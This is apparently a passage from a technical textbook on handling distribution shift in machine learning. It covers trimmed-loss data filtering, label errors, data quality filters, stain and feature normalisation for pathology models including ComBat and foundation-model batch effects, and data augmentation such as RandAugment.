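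The loss-based method looks for the parameters and the subset $S$ of training examples that together give the lowest loss, where $\alpha$ is the share of examples to keep:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \min_{S:\,|S| = \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor} \; \sum_{i \in S} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call this the trimmed loss. Trying every subset would take far too long, so Shen and Sanghavi approximate it:

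1. Train a model on all the examples.
2. Compute the loss of each example and keep the share $\alpha$ with the lowest losses.
3. Train again on the examples kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

The method relies on networks fitting correct labels sooner than wrong ones. A fully trained network may have memorised both, so Shen and Sanghavi cut training short in the first rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives their test accuracies on CIFAR-10 after they replaced some labels at random.

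| Correct labels | Training on everything | Trimmed loss | Training on the correct examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 70% | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| 90% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

These are large gains, but Shen and Sanghavi knew the true share of correct labels and set $\alpha$ five points below it. Trimming too much lowers accuracy. On the digits with 90% correct labels and systematic errors, accuracy was 92.4% without trimming, 92.7% when they kept 85% of the examples, and 90.6% when they kept 75%, which deletes at least a sixth of the correct examples. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about new domains.

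Removing high-loss examples could be harmful on Waterbirds, where 240 training images (5%) show a bird on the unusual background for its class. A classifier that relies on the background has its highest losses on these images, so keeping only the 95% of images with the lowest losses could delete all 240. The background would then predict the class perfectly in the remaining data. Methods for raising the lowest group accuracy instead give high-loss examples extra weight.

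### What trimming guarantees

The usual justification for trimming rests on a model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. It treats the training data as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_0 + \varepsilon\, Q$$

The task is to learn about the distribution of interest, $P_0$, from a sample in which a share $\varepsilon$ is contaminated by draws from $Q$, which can be any distribution. A single extreme value can move the mean arbitrarily far, while the median withstands contamination of up to half the sample. In linear regression, the exact trimmed-loss estimate can also withstand a contaminated share approaching one half.

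Shen and Sanghavi proved a related result for their repeated procedure. In the linear case, clean examples follow $y = \phi(x)^\top \theta^\star + e$ with random noise $e$ of size $\sigma$, while the other examples have arbitrary values of $y$. The inputs themselves are uncorrupted. If enough examples are clean, and the developer keeps a smaller share than the clean one, then with high probability

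$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta^\star \rVert \le \tfrac12 \lVert \theta_t - \theta^\star \rVert + C\sigma$$

for some constant $C$. Each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error that depends on the noise. That error need not vanish with more data.

The guarantee concerns $\theta^\star$, the relation in $P_0$, so it is useful in a new domain only if that relation also holds there. The mathematics does not require $Q$ to consist of mistakes, so $Q$ could be correct data from a minority of patients. Shen and Sanghavi also analysed data from several groups, each with its own valid relation. If the procedure keeps a share of the data smaller than one group's share, and starts close enough to that group's relation, it converges to that relation and leaves the other groups out.

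Shen and Sanghavi saw the same behaviour in an image-generating model. Its training set was 80% handwritten digits and 20% pictures of clothing, and after five rounds all the images kept were digits. They intended this result, because they had declared the clothing to be contamination. The same procedure could remove the slides from a hospital that supplies 20% of the training set.

Whether filtering helps depends on the target distribution. Suppose a rare group makes up 5% of the training data but half of the data the model receives in deployment.

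| | Common group | Rare group | Training mixture | Mixture in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trimming | 94% | 80% | 93.3% | 87% |
| With trimming | 96% | 60% | 94.2% | 78% |

On test data that resemble the training data, trimming seems to help by almost a point. In use it costs nine.

### Wrong labels in benchmark data

Real datasets contain many wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used image, text and sound test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

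They obtained predicted probabilities for each example from a model that had not trained on that example's label. From these they estimated how often each class gets mistaken for each other class, and hence the total number of errors. They flagged that many examples, starting with those where the labelled class had the lowest probability compared with the most probable other class. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged example, or at a random sample in the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted its label.

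| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% |

Across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. A developer who deleted every flagged CIFAR-10 image would remove four correct images for each wrong one. One of the correct images flagged shows an aeroplane from inside the cockpit, looking out at the runway, the kind of rare view that a cleaned dataset would lack.

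Many confirmed errors have no simple correction. A majority of workers agreed on the suggested replacement label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet. For the rest, they saw both classes or neither in the image, or could not agree.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but that larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. A large network can evidently learn the labelling habits of one source, which does not help in a domain where other people assign the labels.

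### The value of rare examples

In 2019 Vitaly Feldman proposed a theory of why accurate models memorise odd examples. It assumes that data contain many small subpopulations, some with only one example in the training set, and that a model can't do well on a subpopulation without training on an example from it. From the training data alone, a single correct example may be statistically indistinguishable from an outlier or a mislabelled example. A learner that memorises none of them therefore loses accuracy on the rare subpopulations.

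Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory. They defined the memorisation of example $i$ as the difference it makes to the model's accuracy on itself:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

Here $h$ is the trained model, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For each example, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. This avoided the millions of training runs needed to leave out one example at a time. They used the same models to measure how much each training image affected each test image.

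Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly raised accuracy on a test image of the same class. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which each depended on only one training image. The researchers then deleted the training images in those pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

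The drop on those 888 images accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. If such images made up 40% of the data in a new domain instead of 9%, and nothing else changed, the same deletion would cause an overall drop of about 11 points instead of 2.5. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates, which exaggerate the value of memorising. However, more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects and mostly showed similar but separate scenes.

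Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet training examples with the highest memorisation scores. This lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random 32%, even though the high-scoring examples were a mixture of unusual images, outliers and mislabelled images.

### Quality filters for web text

Developers of language models can't inspect billions of web pages, so many use a classifier to decide which to keep. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the common procedure. The developer chooses a small reference set of good text, trains a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages, scores every page and keeps the top fraction. With an ideal classifier and equal numbers of both kinds in training, the score is

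$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

This ranks pages by the ratio $p_{\text{ref}}/p_{\text{web}}$. Suppose encyclopaedia-style pages are 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while worked science problems are 2% and 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 20, so the science problems rank higher, although they are rarer in the reference set.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on filtered text. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but strict filtering often made predictions on the reference text worse. When the researchers divided one reference set into tenths by score, loss on the highest-scoring tenth fell steadily as the filter became stricter, while loss on the lowest-scoring tenth rose sharply.

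Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's score measures general quality. If it did, a model trained on high-scoring text might outperform one trained on low-scoring text, even when both are tested on low-scoring text. This mostly happened in a control experiment where they lowered quality by scrambling documents, but not when they used the classifier's scores. They conclude that the score mainly reflects similarity in style or subject. A better benchmark result after filtering is therefore weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar text.

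In another experiment, training on text filtered a second time, down to the top 1%, gave 53.8% accuracy, while training on the larger reference set that guided the filtering gave 50.1%. The reference set also came from the web data, filtered down to a fifth, so the result doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than carefully edited text.

A quality filter can favour some groups of writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points above those about food, after allowing for length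 and pronouns. Using first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by five points. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model on the filtered text, so they did not measure the effect on accuracy for writers whose work the filter removes.

Filters can also leave out whole kinds of material. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) finds that a widely used filter, DCLM-fastText, probably selects too little code. In the paper's experiments, adding code chosen for its diversity to the filtered web text gave the best overall results.

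### Quality filters for images with captions

Developers often filter images from the web with CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable vectors. They keep an image if its vector is close enough to its caption's. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs, of which the filter kept 30%.

English captions passed the filter 48% of the time. Since they made up 35.5% of the sample, captions in other languages must have passed only about 20% of the time, and the English share must have risen to about 57%. Among images with a single face, software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Images that software grouped as Black passed more often than those it grouped as White, so the filter didn't always favour the majority. All these group labels are automated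 guesses, and the audit measured only which data the filter selected, not the accuracy of models trained on that data.

Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, report accuracy under distribution shift. They trained a scoring model to favour image-caption pairs that reduce the loss on chosen tasks, then combined this approach with 12 existing scores. The table gives results on a benchmark that fixes the model and the amount of training, so only the data differ. The shifted test sets contain ImageNet classes in other forms, such as sketches.

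| Filter | ImageNet | Shifted versions of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from 2023 | 30.5% | 24.3% |
| Three earlier filters combined | 38.1% | 31.0% |
| Shechter and Carmon's best for ImageNet | 40.1% | 31.1% |

Better filtering raised both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift, the latter by 6.8 points over the 2023 baseline. But the last two points gained on ImageNet came with almost no gain on its shifted versions. These figures only compare filters with one another, so they don't show how much filtering improves on training on all the data.

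Accuracy on ImageNet and its variants is also a poor measure of how well a model handles homes and places that are rare on the English-language web. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models with equal compute on 10 billion or 100 billion distinct image-text pairs, without quality filtering. For their largest model, the bigger collection raised ImageNet accuracy only from 74.4% to 75.1%. It raised accuracy in identifying where a picture came from, tested on Dollar Street's photographs of household items from around the world, from 40.9% to 46.3%. Rare content apparently affects the model only when the collection is very large.

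Wang and colleagues report that filtering with CLIP disproportionately removes such cultural content, even from a collection of 100 billion pairs. Their CLIP-filtered set contained only English captions, so it is hard to separate the effect of the quality score from that of language. Language alone can affect results. According to *FineVision* (2025), Pouget and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping only English captions improved results on Western benchmarks but harmed performance for poorer, underrepresented groups.

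Filtering can also reduce average performance on ordinary benchmarks. *FineVision* prompted a model to score vision-language training examples on four kinds of quality. Training on the full dataset gave better average results than training on any subset chosen by combining the four scores. This finding applies only to those scores.

### Before deleting anything

Developers should count deletions separately for each domain, class and known group, because the overall share can hide a large local loss. If group $g$ has share $q_g$ before filtering and the filter removes a fraction $r_g$ of it, its new share is

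$$q_g' = \frac{q_g(1-r_g)}{\sum_h q_h(1-r_h)}$$

Suppose a rural hospital supplies 5% of the images, and a filter removes 40% of the hospital's images but 8% of the rest. The filter removes only 9.6% of images overall, but the hospital's share falls to 3.3%. The number of images left also matters. A filter that removed 40% of the 56 images of waterbirds on land would leave about 34.

People who know the subject should then inspect a random sample of the deletions from each group and sort them into recording errors, wrong labels and correct cases. The sample shows how many good examples the detector removes for each bad one, a ratio that varied widely between Northcutt and colleagues' datasets. Developers can sometimes repair a faulty record or correct its label instead of deleting it. They should keep the original data and record the detector, its cut-off and the reason for each deletion,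 so that they can restore deleted examples.

To measure the effect of filtering, developers can train on the full set, the filtered set and a set with the same number of examples removed at random. The last set shows how much of any change comes from having less data. Each version needs several training runs and a score for every group on validation data from a domain absent from training. Developers should fit the outlier detector on the training data alone to avoid leakage.

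The validation and test sets need different treatment from the training set. Developers can correct wrong labels in them, but removing examples that a detector flags as unusual makes the test easier. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images with gradually stronger changes, some images no longer showed the intended object and had to be removed. A CLIP-based filter also removed more of the hard images, so the measured drop in accuracy was smaller than on a manually checked set.

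## Normalising inputs and features

After cleaning the training set, developers put its inputs on a common scale. One scanner may produce slightly brighter images than another, and two laboratories may report the same blood value in different units. Normalisation removes such differences in scale, offset, colour or style, but if disease partly causes the differences, removing them also removes some evidence of the disease.

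### Standardisation

The usual method subtracts the training mean of each feature $j$ and divides by its training standard deviation:

$$\tilde x_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}-\mu_j^{\text{train}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{train}}}$$

Developers compute both constants on the training set alone, to avoid leakage, and store them with the model. The method needs nothing else at deployment, so it works for a single patient from an unknown hospital. Adel and colleagues recommend putting features on a common scale mainly because features with large values can otherwise dominate training.

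Standardising features with training statistics does not correct a shift between domains. If a new hospital's equipment reads 10 units too high on a feature with a training standard deviation of 5, the standardised values are still too high, by 2 standard deviations.

Standardising within each domain $d$ uses that domain's own mean and standard deviation:

$$\tilde x_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}-\mu_{dj}}{\sigma_{dj}}$$

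Suppose hospital $d$ records $x = a_d u + b_d$, where $u$ is the true quantity, and the equipment determines the scale $a_d > 0$ and the offset $b_d$. Both constants then cancel:

$$\frac{x-\mu_d(x)}{\sigma_d(x)} = \frac{u-\mu_d(u)}{\sigma_d(u)}$$

This method requires extra information at deployment. The system needs a label for the hospital each input comes from, and a sample of unlabelled inputs from that hospital before it can process the first one. With $m$ independent patients, the estimated mean is typically wrong by $1/\sqrt m$ standard deviations, or 0.2 for 25 patients and 0.05 for 400. The method also assumes that $u$ has the same mean and spread in every hospital.

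### When hospitals differ in prevalence

That assumption fails if a larger share of patients are sick at one hospital than at another. Suppose a feature has an average of 0 in healthy people and 4 in people with a disease, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in both groups. Half of the people tested at hospital A have the disease, compared with a tenth at hospital B. Both hospitals measure the feature correctly, and a developer subtracts each hospital's mean from its data.

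| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the disease | 50% | 10% |
| Mean before centring | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Average of healthy people after centring | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Average of people with the disease after centring | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| False positives at a threshold of 0 | 2.3% | 34.5% |

Without centring, a threshold of 2 would give 2.3% false positives in both hospitals. At hospital B, centring raises false positives from about 20 to about 310 per 1,000 people tested. If the disease adds $\Delta$ units and a share $\pi_d$ of people have it, the false-positive rate after centring, at a threshold of 0, is $\Phi(-\Delta\pi_d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a screening programme with 1% prevalence, this rate would be 48%.

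Dividing by each hospital's standard deviation doesn't help, because it leaves every value on the same side of zero. Centring on the median is worse here. The median is 2 at hospital A but 0.14 at hospital B, so 44% of healthy people at B would test positive.

Centring can still reduce false positives at hospital B, but only if B's equipment adds more than 1.6 units to every value, which is the difference that prevalence creates between the two hospitals' means. At exactly 1.6 units, the uncentred threshold of 2 would give the same false positive rate as centring, 34.5%. Developers can avoid this trade-off by estimating the equipment offset from comparable people, such as healthy volunteers at both hospitals, or from a reference sample that both hospitals measure.

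### ComBat

ComBat tries to separate the effect of a site from the characteristics of its patients. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published it in 2007 for gene-expression data. It models feature $j$ of person $i$ at site $d$ as

$$x_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j^\top z_i + \gamma_{dj} + \delta_{dj}\,e_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the overall level, $z_i$ contains known characteristics such as age or diagnosis, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The site contributes an offset $\gamma_{dj}$ and a scale factor $\delta_{dj}$. The procedure has four steps:

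1. Fit $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ by regression on the data from all sites, allowing each site its own offset.
2. Estimate each site's offset and scale from what $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ leave unexplained.
3. Pull each estimate towards the site's average over all features. The pull is stronger for sites with few people, whose separate estimates are unreliable.
4. Remove the site's offset and scale, and add the other terms back:

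$$x^{*}_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}-\hat\alpha_j-\hat\beta_j^\top z_i-\hat\gamma^{*}_{dj}}{\hat\delta^{*}_{dj}} + \hat\alpha_j+\hat\beta_j^\top z_i$$

If $z_i$ includes the diagnosis, the regression attributes the difference in prevalence to disease, and the false positives of the last example disappear. Researchers can include it when they analyse existing data, but a deployed classifier cannot, because it has to predict the diagnosis, and using the diagnoses of test cases would leak their labels. ComBat also needs data from a new site before it can correct anything there. If one hospital supplies all the cancers and another all the healthy samples, no regression can separate the effects of disease and hospital.

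ComBat works on tables of measurements. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* points out that this limits its direct use on images, which need their own methods.

### Stain normalisation of tissue slides

Most tissue slides contain two dyes, haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours the surrounding tissue pink. Laboratories use different recipes, so the same tissue can look quite different. Stain normalisation recolours each slide to resemble a reference slide. Macenko's method, from 2009, is a common choice.

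1. **Convert brightness to optical density.** If clear glass transmits light of intensity $I_0$ and the tissue transmits $I$, the density is $D = -\log_{10}(I/I_0)$. A layer of dye that transmits 25% of red light has a density of 0.6. Two such layers transmit 6.25% and have a density of 1.2. Densities add up, so a pixel's red, green and blue densities are a weighted sum of the two dye colours, $D = WC$. The matrix $W$ contains the dye colours and $C$ the amount of each dye.
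2. **Find the dye colours.** After nearly clear pixels have been dropped, the densities of the rest lie close to a plane, which a singular value decomposition finds. Pixels in this plane range from almost pure haematoxylin to almost pure eosin, and directions near the two extremes serve as the columns of $W$.
3. **Separate the dyes.** Least squares gives the amounts $C$ for each pixel.
4. **Match the reference.** The method rescales the amounts of each dye so that a high percentile, usually the 99th, equals that of the reference slide. This gives $C'$.
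5. **Recompose the image** with the reference slide's dye colours: $I' = I_0 \cdot 10^{-W_{\text{ref}}C'}$.

Reinhard's method, from 2001, does not separate the dyes. It converts the image to a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour, then gives each channel the reference's mean and standard deviation:

$$x' = \frac{x-\mu_{\text{image}}}{\sigma_{\text{image}}}\,\sigma_{\text{ref}} + \mu_{\text{ref}}$$

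Both methods need only the slide and the reference, so they work on the first slide from an unknown hospital. But they can also remove evidence of disease. A patch crowded with tumour nuclei has more haematoxylin than average, so matching it to an average patch makes it paler. Computing the statistics over a whole slide instead of a single patch reduces this problem, but a slide with a large tumour still has different statistics from one without.

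Some stain normalisation methods do not match the reference colours well. *Staining normalization in histopathology* (Khan, Härkönen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods using four measures of how closely an image's colours matched the reference. Sixty-six laboratories in 11 countries stained sections from the same blocks of skin, kidney and colon, so nearly all the variation came from staining. Vahadane's method, which separates the dyes, gave a worse match than no normalisation on all four measures and all three tissues. Macenko's method improved the match for kidney and colon, but made it worse on three of the four measures for skin. Simple histogram matching, which forces the whole distribution of colours to equal the reference's, gave the best match.

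The study's design favours histogram matching because sections from one block contain nearly the same tissue. In a hospital, one slide may be mostly fat and the next mostly tumour, so their colours should differ. The study measured colour and structure in the images but did not measure the accuracy of a classifier trained on them.

### Normalisation compared with colour augmentation

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) made the classic comparison of accuracy in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*. They trained image classifiers on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested them on nine sets of images with different staining, most from other laboratories. The four tasks were to find dividing cells, lymph-node tumours and prostate epithelium, and to distinguish nine types of colorectal tissue. They combined several normalisation methods with several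 kinds of augmentation, including random colour changes to the training images, and trained 760 networks in all.

The table shows their published AUC scores, averaged over the nine test sets. The right-hand column shows the scores with colour augmentation and mild changes to brightness, contrast and shape added.

| Normalisation | Only rotation and mirroring | With colour augmentation |
|---|---|---|
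| None | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Macenko's dye separation | 0.867 | 0.915 |
| Colour matching guided by cell nuclei | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Style-transfer network | 0.733 | 0.947 |
| Network trained to undo colour changes | 0.918 | 0.946 |

Normalisation helped greatly when the classifier was trained on only one hospital's colours. With colour augmentation, it added nothing on average, and Macenko's method lowered the score. Tellez and colleagues suggest that the older methods may hide useful features. The gain from augmentation came mainly from varying colour. Without changes of hue, the same augmentation averaged only 0.716 on unnormalised images.

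They concluded that developers should always use colour augmentation and could omit normalisation with little loss of performance. Normalising a large slide took between 22 and 218 minutes on their equipment, depending on the method. They trained every classifier on slides from a single hospital, and used only four slides for the lymph-node task, so a model with more varied training data would probably score higher than 0.672.

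Recent work still reports large gains from normalising images. In *SemaNorm*, Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) also trained a network to undo artificial colour changes, with penalties for altering the nuclei or the features that a pretrained pathology model extracts from the image. They then trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on the three training hospitals of Camelyon17 and tested it on the fifth hospital.

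| Normalisation | Accuracy at the unseen hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 78.1% |
| Reinhard | 83.2% |
| Macenko | 85.7% |
| SemaNorm | 91.6% |

These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of one to two points, so the order is fairly clear for this hospital. But the comparison leaves out colour augmentation, which needs fewer resources and removed most of the benefit of normalisation in 2019. To test whether a normaliser is worth using, developers should train with and without the normaliser, keeping the colour augmentation the same, and compare the scores on a hospital absent from training.

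### Normalisation inside a network

Many image networks also normalise their intermediate features. An image network consists of layers, each with many channels, and a channel is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Let $h_{icp}$ be the value of channel $c$ at position $p$ in image $i$. Batch normalisation computes the channel's mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ over all positions in a small batch of training images:

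$$\hat h_{icp} = \frac{h_{icp}-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network then applies a scale and an offset that it learns for each channel. During training it keeps running averages of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$. After training it normally uses these averages to normalise inputs, so that the prediction for one image doesn't depend on which other images are in the same batch.

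The stored averages describe only the training domains. Suppose a channel's normalised values follow a standard normal distribution in training, and the next step sets negative values to zero. About half of the values pass through unchanged. If staining at a new hospital raises the channel by two standard deviations, 98% pass through, and later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Recomputing the averages on unlabelled images from the new hospital can correct part of this shift at deployment.

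Instance normalisation uses the same formula but computes the mean $\mu_{ic}$ and variance $\sigma_{ic}^2$ over the positions of a single image. If a change of style multiplies a whole channel by a positive constant and adds another constant, instance normalisation removes both (apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$), just as standardisation within a domain removes a hospital's scale and offset. The computation is the same in training and in use, and it needs no stored averages or other images from the hospital.

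The drawback of instance normalisation is that it also removes the average strength of each channel. If a channel responds to nuclei, patches with many nuclei and patches with few will have the same mean in that channel. The pattern of high and low values remains, but the model loses a direct sign of tumour. One compromise is to use instance normalisation only in early layers, which respond mostly to colour and texture, or only for some channels. This assumes that those layers or channels contain most of the differences in style but not most of the evidence for the label.

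### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Many developers now start from a *pathology foundation model*, a large network pretrained on unlabelled slide images, usually from many hospitals. The model turns each patch into a vector of features, and the developer trains only a small classifier on these vectors. Such varied pretraining might be expected to make the features insensitive to staining.

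In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that the models do not eliminate these effects. They tested nine models by training a linear classifier to predict which hospital a patch came from, using the patch's features, with separate patients for training and testing. The table gives the accuracy for most of the models.

| Slides | Guessing | Original patches | After Reinhard or Macenko normalisation |
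|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, two hospitals | 50% | almost 100% | over 97% |
| Lung cancer, five sites | 20% | over 90% | over 80% |

Stain normalisation removes only part of the signature. Reinhard's method sets the mean and standard deviation of three colour channels, which is six numbers per image, whereas a feature vector from UNI, one of the models tested, has 1,024 entries. Differences in section thickness or scanner can leave traces that have little to do with average colour.

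A scanner or hospital signature that remains after normalisation does not necessarily cause errors. In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, patches still clustered by scanner after Macenko normalisation, yet the classifier was highly accurate. The risk of error is greater when the hospital predicts the label in the training data, as the background does in the Waterbirds dataset.

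Kömen and colleagues tested this with 30,000 training patches from two hospitals. Their test set contained only normal patches from the first hospital and only tumour patches from the second. When half of the training patches from each hospital showed tumour, accuracy was above 90%. It was considerably lower when 83% of those from the first hospital and 17% of those from the second showed tumour, even though 5,000 training patches went against the link between hospital and label. When all the tumour patches came from the first hospital, accuracy was worse than guessing, even with normalisation. This last result is less surprising, since the labels in that training set could be predicted equally well from the tissue or the hospital. Normalisation raised accuracy after training on the unbalanced sets, but not to the level reached with the balanced one.

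de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a robustness index. For each patch, they find the 50 patches with the most similar features. They then count how many of these neighbours share its cancer type $y$ and how many share its medical centre $c$:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\mathbf{1}(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\mathbf{1}(c_j=c_i)}$$

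Only one of ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score given in the paper is 0.74, for Phikon-v2, whose features identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. A score of 1 is not a high standard, because pure noise would also score about 1 given the numbers of patches per cancer type and centre in this dataset. The index compares the influence of cancer type with that of centre and does not measure how useful the features are.

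More recent models have the same weakness. In June 2026, BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reported results from PathoROB, a benchmark its researchers helped build with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. All 20 foundation models tested had robustness deficits, and the hospital each patch came from could be predicted from their features with 88–98% accuracy. Larger models with more diverse training data did better, as did models trained on both images and text. Corrections applied after pretraining substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it.

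ComBat, applied to the features, has a mixed record. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on every combination of six foundation models, four datasets and two ways of merging patch features into a slide prediction. The study varied the correlation between hospital and class in the training data from none to complete, kept the test data uncorrelated, and summarised accuracy over the whole range in one score. ComBat lowered this score in 34 of the 48 combinations, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points.

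ComBat's effect depended on the dataset. On lymph-node slides, it raised the score in 9 of 12 combinations, once by almost 8 points. On one set of breast-cancer slides, it lowered the score in 11 of 12, once by more than 8 points. Carretero and colleagues suggest that the correction may remove information about the class. If one of the two hospitals in the example supplies most of the cancers, its average contains much of the cancer signal, and subtracting that average removes that signal too.

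Developers can also choose or train a foundation model for robustness. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three benchmarks and found similar rankings on each, with a correlation of about 0.90. Robustness on public slides is therefore a reasonable guide to choosing a model, at least for similar kinds of tissue. *HERO* (2026) reports that its model, trained on 500 million patches from about 575,000 slides, was the most robust to hospital, scanner and stain among those compared. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends further training on matched images of the same tissue acquired under different technical conditions. Because the biology is the same in each pair, the differences show technical effects without the confounding of hospital and disease that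 can make ComBat fail.

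## Augmentation with general-purpose changes

Normalisation makes new inputs resemble the training data, whereas augmentation varies the training data to cover more of what a new domain might contain. General-purpose augmentation uses changes that suit many kinds of image, such as crops and small rotations, while targeted augmentation imitates one known difference between domains, such as a difference in staining.

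### Training on a wider distribution

Let $t$ be an alteration, such as a rotation by seven degrees, and let $\mathcal T$ be the distribution from which the developer draws alterations. Augmentation replaces each training image with a random altered copy, and training minimises the loss averaged over the alterations:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

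Computing the full average would take too long, so the training program draws one new alteration each time it loads an image. A network trained for 100 passes through the data receives 100 versions of each image. Validation and test images normally stay unaltered.

Augmentation with general-purpose changes amounts to ordinary training on a wider distribution. Suppose the training slides have a brightness near 100 and a new hospital's slides have a brightness near 140. Multiplying the brightness of each training image by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.4 spreads the training slides from about 70 to 140, so the new slides fall at the edge of the training range instead of far outside it. But changing the brightness cannot produce a kind of tumour that the training slides lack.

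Every altered copy keeps its original label, so augmentation assumes that $p(y\mid t(x)) = p(y\mid x)$. This can fail for handwritten digits. A 6 rotated by ten degrees is still a 6, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9 that is still labelled 6. If the two digits were exact rotations of each other and the developer drew angles from the whole circle, no classifier could tell the altered sixes from the altered nines. The same rotations are harmless for tissue slides because a slide has no right way up.

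### Crops, colour changes and RandAugment

For images of 32 by 32 pixels, developers commonly add a four-pixel border, cut out a random 32 by 32 window and mirror it half the time. For larger photographs, they cut out a random rectangle and resize it to the network's input size. A very small rectangle may miss the object, making the label wrong. Colour changes multiply brightness, contrast and saturation by random factors, for instance between 0.6 and 1.4.

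Developers have to decide which changes to use and how strong to make them. AutoAugment, an earlier method, searched a huge space of combinations. To save time, such methods search with a simpler network on part of the data, as *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) explains. The strength chosen this way may not suit the full network and dataset, because larger networks and larger datasets needed stronger augmentation, according to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021).

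*RandAugment* (2019) replaced the search with two settings, the number of operations $N$ and a shared strength $M$:

1. List the available operations, such as rotating, shearing, shifting, changing contrast and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels).
2. For each image, draw $N$ operations at random, all with equal probability.
3. Apply them one after another at strength $M$. If the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the largest rotation is 30 degrees, $M=5$ means 15 degrees.
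4. Train with several pairs of $N$ and $M$ and keep the pair with the best validation score.

Testing three values of $N$ and five of $M$ takes only 15 training runs, and each run can use the full network and dataset. RandAugment matched or beat the earlier automatic methods on ordinary test sets. However, tuning on a validation set from the training domains favours the strength that suits those domains, which may be too weak for a new one.

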